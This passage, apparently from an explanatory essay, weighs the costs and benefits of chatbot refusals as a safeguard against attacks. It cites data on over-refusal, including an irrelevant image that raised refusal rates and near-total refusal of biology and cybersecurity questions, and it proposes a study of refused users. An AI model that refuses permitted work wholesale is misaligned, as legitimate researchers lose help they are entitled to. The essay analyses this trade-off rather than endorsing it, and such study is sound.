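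Such calculations can change greatly with the assumed number of attackers. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) examined an accidental safeguard, in which attaching an irrelevant image to a request made several chatbots refuse more often. It calculated how many times worse a harmful answer must be than a wrongful refusal for the extra refusals to be worthwhile. The result varied by a factor of up to 2.4 between chatbots, but by a factor of 100 depending on the assumed share of harmful requests, which the study didn't measure.

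A blanket rule can be justified even when attackers are rare, if the harm they could do is severe enough. If each attacker's expected death toll were 100 times higher, the rule would be worthwhile at any cost below about $88 per wrongful refusal. Anthropic relied on severity to justify blocking almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such states presumably have excellent substitutes for a chatbot, so refusals may prevent only a tiny percentage of the harm they could do, but that harm is so large that preventing even this much can justify a lot of inconvenience.

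Biologists bore most of that burden. The testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Other users were affected much less. Over 95% of sessions never triggered the safeguards, according to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, and a blocked question usually went to an older Claude model instead of going unanswered. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. Shootings and stabbings kill far fewer people than a successful biological weapon could, so a selective rule is much easier to defend for them than a blanket one.

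### A study that would improve the estimate

The most direct test would be to randomly assign would-be attackers to a chatbot that helps or one that refuses, then count the attacks. No ethics board would allow this, and it would also be impractical, because researchers would need about 850 attacks across two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17.5% reduction.

A harmless version could still measure three of the inputs. Researchers would recruit several thousand people who agree to have their searches and chats recorded for a few weeks, and give each person a difficult practical task, such as repairing a broken radio. One group's chatbot would help, another's would refuse every question about the task, and a third's would give only general answers. Everyone could use any other source. The researchers would record who switched to another source, how long it took and who gave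 up, and assessors who didn't know which group each person was in would test the radios. In the uplift trials, researchers told people which tools they could use, so the results couldn't show what people do when one tool fails.

Payment could serve as a proxy for determination. If 10% of refused participants gave up when offered $20 for success but almost none did when offered $2,000, **g** would probably be close to zero for someone set on killing. If a fair number still gave up at $2,000, the 5% in the example would seem more reasonable.

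The study would have to be large. Estimating a 5% rate of giving up to within two percentage points would take about 460 refused people, and that rate would still include those who would have given up even with help. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 45% one (an **Hs** of 0.9) would take roughly 1,560 people per group. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total.

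Even in a perfect version of the study, a task involving radios would be very different from planning a massacre. Paying participants wouldn't give them an attacker's rage or despair, and they would have no reason to fear the police. They may also persist longer than they would alone because they know researchers are recording them. The researchers might find a real threat among thousands of recorded search histories, so they would need a plan for reporting it and would have to tell participants about it in advance. Anyone considering violence would then probably decline to take part.

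AI companies could fill part of that gap with their own records. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. If it includes how many users the company flagged and referred, and how many of them the police judged dangerous, those figures could replace some of the guesses about detection.
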